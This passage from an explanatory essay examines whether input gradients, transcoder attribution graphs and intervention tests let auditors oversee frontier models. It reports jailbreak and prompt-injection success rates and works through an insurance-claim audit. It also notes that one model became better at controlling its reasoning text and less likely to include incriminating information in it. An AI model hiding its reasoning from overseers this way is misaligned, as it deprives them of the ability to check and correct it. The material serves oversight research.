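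*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) repeated the comparison starting from a noisy grey image. Following the gradient to make the image match a text produced mainly noise with standard CLIP, but clearly recognisable features with robust CLIP, including paintings and public figures from the training data. In *Robustness in Both Domains*, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) report that a robust image encoder lowered a large CLIP model's accuracy on ImageNet photographs only slightly, from 76.4% to 74.7%, and raised its accuracy under attack from 0% to 47.6%.

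The image findings hold at this scale and with free-form text in place of fixed classes. But the evidence again consists largely of generated pictures, and Direct Ascent Synthesis got recognisable pictures from standard CLIP by representing the image differently. *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP* (2024) notes that CLIPAG, despite its robust gradients, needs to average over altered copies of the image, which suggests that the gradient from a single view isn't informative enough for realistic pictures.

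Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran the same kind of test on text. They trained CLIP's text encoder to keep a caption's embedding almost unchanged when an attacker alters one character. They then tried to recover the words of 100 captions from their final embeddings, using a gradient-based search that started from random tokens.

| Model | Words recovered, standard | Words recovered, robust | Word-order score (BLEU), standard | Word-order score (BLEU), robust |
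|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | 34.4% | 46.4% | 8.3 | 12.2 |
| ViT-H/14 | 33.5% | 49.0% | 8.9 | 13.7 |
| ViT-g/14 | 43.7% | 54.8% | 5.6 | 12.2 |

This search is the text counterpart of generating an image by following a classifier's gradient, and robust training helped in all three models. The first-order argument doesn't explain why, because changing a character replaces whole tokens, so the embeddings jump instead of moving by a small step. The searches on robust encoders also ended with embeddings closer to the target, so part of the gain may come from an easier search. Even if so, the gradient better indicated which real words would bring the embedding closer.

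## Relying on gradients to oversee models that are not robust

To apply these results to a frontier model, an overseer first needs to know whether the model is robust. Developers publish robustness figures, but for text attacks such as jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in something the model reads, such as an email or a web page, and meant to divert it from the user's task.

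### How robust frontier models are

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of prompt injections hidden in outside material, up from 96.23%. OpenAI also reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the strongest automated search jailbroke Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 11.5% of 7,826 harmful requests.

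These rates depend heavily on the setting and the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports figures from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, an injection attack succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes rewarding one model for attacks that succeed and other models for resisting them and completing their original tasks. OpenAI calls this adversarial training, and in outline it resembles the objective that researchers use for images. But the attacker chooses words, and the description mentions no perturbation budget or norm. No developer appears to have reported training a frontier model to keep its output nearly constant under every small change to its input.

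Training on text attacks constrains the output only at the embeddings of real tokens, not between them. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues exploited this gap to build text classifiers with misleading gradients. A model could therefore resist every text attack and still have uninformative gradients. Training on text attacks may also smooth the function, but no one seems to have published a measurement of this in a frontier model.

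Many frontier models also accept images, which attackers can change by tiny amounts. The image tests in the Astra card don't measure robustness to such changes, because they use harmful requests that combine text and pictures. Among models that outsiders can inspect, *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* concludes that even the most robust image classifiers are far less robust than human vision. When reading a frontier model's gradients, overseers should assume that the model is not robust.

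People who oversee models increasingly need evidence from inside the model, because its written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what it is doing. OpenAI found that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its reasoning text and less likely to include incriminating information in it. In the card, OpenAI calls for auditing techniques that go beyond reading this text.

### Training the deployed model robustly

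The most direct response is to give the deployed model robust training, which made image gradients legible. There is good evidence that this works for small image classifiers, where people rated the gradient maps higher and the gradients more often highlighted the part of the image that determined the class. That it would also work for a frontier model is an inference. Results from the fine-tuned CLIP models make this more plausible for image inputs, but there is no comparable evidence for generated text.

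Adversarial training with a ten-step attack adds ten forward and backward passes to each training step, so each step takes about 11 times as much computation. Fine-tuning an existing model this way takes far less computation than training one from scratch. Adversarial training also made small classifiers less accurate, by about ten percentage points on CIFAR-10 in one experiment. OpenAI reports that training against GPT‑Red did not affect normal capabilities, but we can't infer from this how much capability a model would lose if it were trained to resist small changes to pixels or embeddings.

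Robust training also produces a different model. If auditors suspect that the original model learned a bad habit, a clean gradient map of the retrained model doesn't show whether the original had it. A habit that relies on an easily visible feature could also survive the retraining. Developers should be especially wary of rewarding legible gradients directly, because the map is no longer independent evidence once training optimises what auditors inspect.

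### Explaining a stand-in

Studying a robust copy would let auditors leave the deployed model unchanged, but the two models differ most where the original relies on fragile patterns. On CIFAR-10, an accuracy gap of ten points means that the two classifiers give different answers on at least a tenth of the images, and a gradient map of the robust classifier can't explain the original's answers on those images.

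A more developed approach replaces parts of the original model with simpler ones. In a transformer, attention layers alternate with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each token's vector separately. A transcoder is a wider network trained to reproduce an MLP's output with only a few of its units, called features, active at once. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) uses cross-layer transcoders, whose features each take input from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a *replacement model*.

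For a single prompt, they then make the match exact:

1. Run the original model, and record its attention patterns and the numbers it divides by to normalise its activations.
2. Run the replacement model with these recorded values held fixed.
3. At each layer and token, add an error term equal to the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's reconstruction.

With these values fixed, each feature's input is a linear function of the activity of earlier features. An *attribution graph* shows how much each feature contributes to later ones and to the output. The contribution of feature s to feature t is

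A(s→t) = aₛ · w(s→t)

where aₛ is the activation of s and w(s→t) is the derivative of t's input with respect to it. This is gradient times input, applied to a function that doesn't bend. If two features have activations of 2 and 3 and weights of 0.5 and −0.2, they contribute 1 and −0.6, and the total of 0.4 is exact. The curvature that causes attribution patching's errors is absent here.

However, the exact match doesn't measure the quality of the transcoder. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the error terms absorb whatever the transcoder fails to capture. Even a transcoder that always returned zero would match the original exactly, because the error terms would contain every MLP output.

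More informative tests remove the error terms, compare the effects of interventions or compare derivatives. Ameisen and colleagues measured agreement on the next token, and *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) did the same in four smaller models. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compared the derivatives of a transcoder with those of the MLP it replaces.

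| Test | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Same most likely next token, varied prompts | 18 layers | 50% |
| Same most likely next token, narrow set of prompts | 0.6 billion parameters | 98.7% |
| Rank correlation between influence in the graph and the effect of removing a feature on a later one | 18 layers | 0.72 |
| Cosine similarity of perturbation effects, one layer later | 18 layers | about 0.8 |
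| Cosine similarity of derivatives, one MLP | Gemma 3 4B | about 0.3 |

The first two results aren't directly comparable. Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts on which the original model was right but less than 80% confident, which makes agreement harder. They also found that differences in the effects of perturbations grew sharply over later layers, especially differences in the size of those effects. A graph can therefore be a decent guide to which features matter but a poor guide to how much they matter.

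Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the transcoders' derivative similarity of 0.3 to the original MLP came entirely from some features that closely copied single neurons. The remaining features reached only about 0.05. Yet transcoders also learned specific, easily named features that neurons lacked. For common two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature responded to the right phrase 75.6% of the time, while the best neuron almost never did. Transcoder features can therefore be legible without being faithful to the MLP, and the same is true of saliency maps and the models they explain.

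Low similarity between derivatives isn't decisive on its own, because a smoother function can predict the effects of larger changes better than the exact derivative. Shabalin and Piotrowski didn't test larger changes, but they found two other reasons to doubt transcoders. When they trained transcoders of a million features with different random seeds, only about 22,000 features had a close match in the other run. And the 50 or so most active neurons, with a small trained correction, reproduced the model's output better than transcoders did, even though they reconstructed the MLP's activations worse. This suggests that some of what transcoders capture has little effect on what the model does.

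Simplification can also remove steps. For one prompt about capital cities, the average path from the words to the answer had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate transcoders for each layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but the longer one contained a loop in which features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced each other. Ameisen and colleagues note that if the original model has such a loop, the cross-layer version would hide it.

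Other gaps matter more for oversight. Because the attention patterns are fixed, a graph doesn't explain why the model attended to some tokens rather than others. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "B" to a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer to the letter B, but not to how the model determined that 1945 was correct. In another case, the model refused a request for password-stealing software after the request was written in scrambled spelling and capitals. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so the researchers couldn't find what caused the refusal. Overseers care most about strange inputs like this one, and transcoders trained on ordinary text are likely to do worst on them.

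The tools have become easier to obtain. *CLT-Forge* (2026) describes open software that trained a cross-layer transcoder for a billion-parameter model in 17 hours on eight processors. Its transcoders had a replacement score of about 0.8, which means about 80% of the influence on the output traced back to the prompt and the rest came from error terms. The score measures how complete the graph is, but it doesn't show that the original model computes its answer in the same way.

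### Repairing the explanation method

Changing the explanation method takes less work than retraining a model or building a stand-in for it. Averaging the gradient over points between two activations removed most of the error in attribution patching on some tasks. But SmoothGrad failed almost as often as the raw gradient on the text classifiers built to mislead.

To keep smoothed gradients faithful to the model, auditors should measure the effects of real changes to one set of inputs, choose the amount of smoothing that makes the gradients best predict those effects, and then test that choice on new inputs.

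A repair can also avoid using learned features. Shabalin and Piotrowski built attribution graphs from the model's own neurons, using relevance patching instead of the true gradient. They tested Gemma 3 27B on a prompt based on conversations where users repeatedly reject the model's answers to impossible puzzles, and the graphs led them to neurons that respond to apology and distress. These graphs left more unexplained than those from one family of transcoders, but less than those from another.

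### Ranking candidates and testing them

The fourth response relies least on the gradient. Auditors use it to choose which inputs or components to examine, then change each one and record what happens. If the gradient is misleading, they waste a test but don't report a finding based on the gradient alone. Ameisen and colleagues use attribution graphs this way, to generate hypotheses that they check by perturbing the original model.

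Earlier work had traced addition in Llama-3.1-8B to 28 neurons in one layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski found transcoder features that matched these neurons, and removing the features' contributions lowered accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%. The drop confirmed that the model needs these features for addition, which a graph alone could only have suggested.

Testing a hundred candidates on a hundred prompts takes 10,000 runs of the model, which is feasible for a serious audit. A harder problem is that this testing only catches false alarms. An audit of the top 20 candidates would have missed the important GPT-2 attention head that attribution patching ranked 27th.

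Random checks can rule out only common failures. Suppose auditors test 300 features that the gradient ranked low and find that none of them matters. They can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of low-ranked features matter. But with around a hundred active features per token, a prompt of 1,000 tokens has about 100,000 active features, so almost 1,000 features that matter could still be ranked low.

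Intervening on one feature at a time can also miss a feature that has a backup. If a model's output is max(a, b) and both inputs equal 1, setting either one to zero leaves the output at 1, while setting both to zero reduces it to 0. Auditors should therefore test related candidate features together as well as separately.

For now, this is the best of the four responses for a frontier model because it depends least on results from small image classifiers. The other three can improve the list of candidates.

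### False confidence and hidden dependence

A clear explanation can make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) measured this with six vision transformers. Two had ordinary training on labelled images, and the other four were foundation models, which developers train on broad data for many uses.

The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into many rarely active features, and showed people what each feature responded to. Some participants then clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new image, a task on which chance performance scores 50. Others described the feature in words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

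| Model | Score for clicks | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, trained on labels | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S, trained on labels (smaller) | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

People were most confident about DINOv2, although its features scored lowest on both clicks and agreement. The differences in confidence are small, but they show that confidence is a bad way to choose between explanations.

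All four foundation models also scored below the labelled model of the same size. Colin and colleagues conclude that interpretability doesn't track capability, since none of its correlations with performance on three tasks was significant. With only six models, this is weak evidence that there is no relationship. The correlations with image classification and with dividing an image into labelled regions were all negative, between −0.48 and −0.77, so a trade-off remains possible. It is safer to conclude that more capable models weren't easier to interpret, so overseers shouldn't expect interpretability to improve as models become more capable.

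Interpretability, as measured by the click scores, correlated strongly with how concentrated a feature's response was in one part of the image (0.91), but hardly at all with how closely the model's important regions matched those that people look at (0.14). A model can rely on the same regions as people and still respond to something there that they can't recognise. The study tested features rather than input gradients, but a gradient that neatly outlines an object also doesn't show whether people could recognise what the model is responding to.

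The opposite mistake is to dismiss a noisy map as meaningless. Ilyas and colleagues trained a working classifier on patterns that looked like noise, so a model can depend on patterns that no person would notice in its gradient. An auditor who filters out that noise to get a cleaner map hides the dependence without removing it from the model. We do not know whether frontier models rely on such patterns as heavily as small image classifiers do.

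### A worked audit

Suppose an insurer uses a frontier model to assess photographs of damaged cars. The model's score is the logit for "approve" minus the logit for "refuse", and for one photograph it is 2. An auditor computes the input gradient of this score and finds it unusually large on a garage's stamp in the corner. The auditor needs to know whether the model approves claims because of the stamp.

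The stamp covers 40 by 40 pixels, or 4,800 values, and the gradient over those values has a Euclidean length of 6. A step of length 0.5 against the gradient should lower the score by 6 × 0.5 = 3, enough to change the decision. This step changes a typical value in the stamp by about two of 256 grey levels, too small a change for anyone to see.

The auditor makes two edits and measures the score after each. The first is the small step against the gradient. The second replaces the stamp with plain background, which still leaves an ordinary photograph because many claims have no stamp. The three accounts predict different results:

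| Account of the large gradient | Small step against the gradient | Stamp replaced with background |
|---|---|---|
| The model is not robust and uses a real pattern in the stamp | Score falls by about 3 | Score falls a lot |
| The raw gradient picked up a local fluctuation | Little change | Little change |
| The model is sensitive to changes that real photographs never contain | Score falls by about 3 | Little change |

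If the first row is right, the flag is confirmed, and the auditor can use a third edit to find out which pattern the model uses. This edit replaces the stamp with a newly printed copy that looks the same but lacks the original's fine texture. If the score hardly changes, the model was using the visible stamp. If the score falls as far as it did without the stamp, the model was using something in the texture that people can't see.

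The result in the second row shows that the flag is wrong, so the auditor can drop it. In the third row, the stamp isn't the reason for ordinary approvals, but the model's sensitivity to it is still a security problem because a fraudster could add the invisible pattern to a photograph. This result would be less worrying for a model that accepts only typed text, because an attacker can't enter an embedding that lies between real tokens.

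The auditor should repeat the edits on a few hundred claims rather than rely on one photograph. The auditor should also make the same edits to other patches of equal size, to learn how much the score moves when nothing important has changed. Results will often be mixed. If the small step lowers the score by 3 and removing the stamp lowers it by 0.8, the model uses the stamp somewhat and is also sensitive to patterns that never occur in that patch.

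These predictions extrapolate from small image classifiers, where small steps along the gradient usually change the answer. That makes the second row unlikely for the gradient as a whole, though it could still be right for one patch. A frontier model might behave differently, but the two edits would show this because they test the model directly.

The same audit could miss the stamp. If the model's internal response to stamps is saturated, the gradient at the stamp's pixels is close to zero, even if removing the stamp would turn every approval into a refusal. The auditor should also compare approval rates for similar claims with and without stamps, and remove the stamp from some photographs where its gradient was close to zero and rerun the model.
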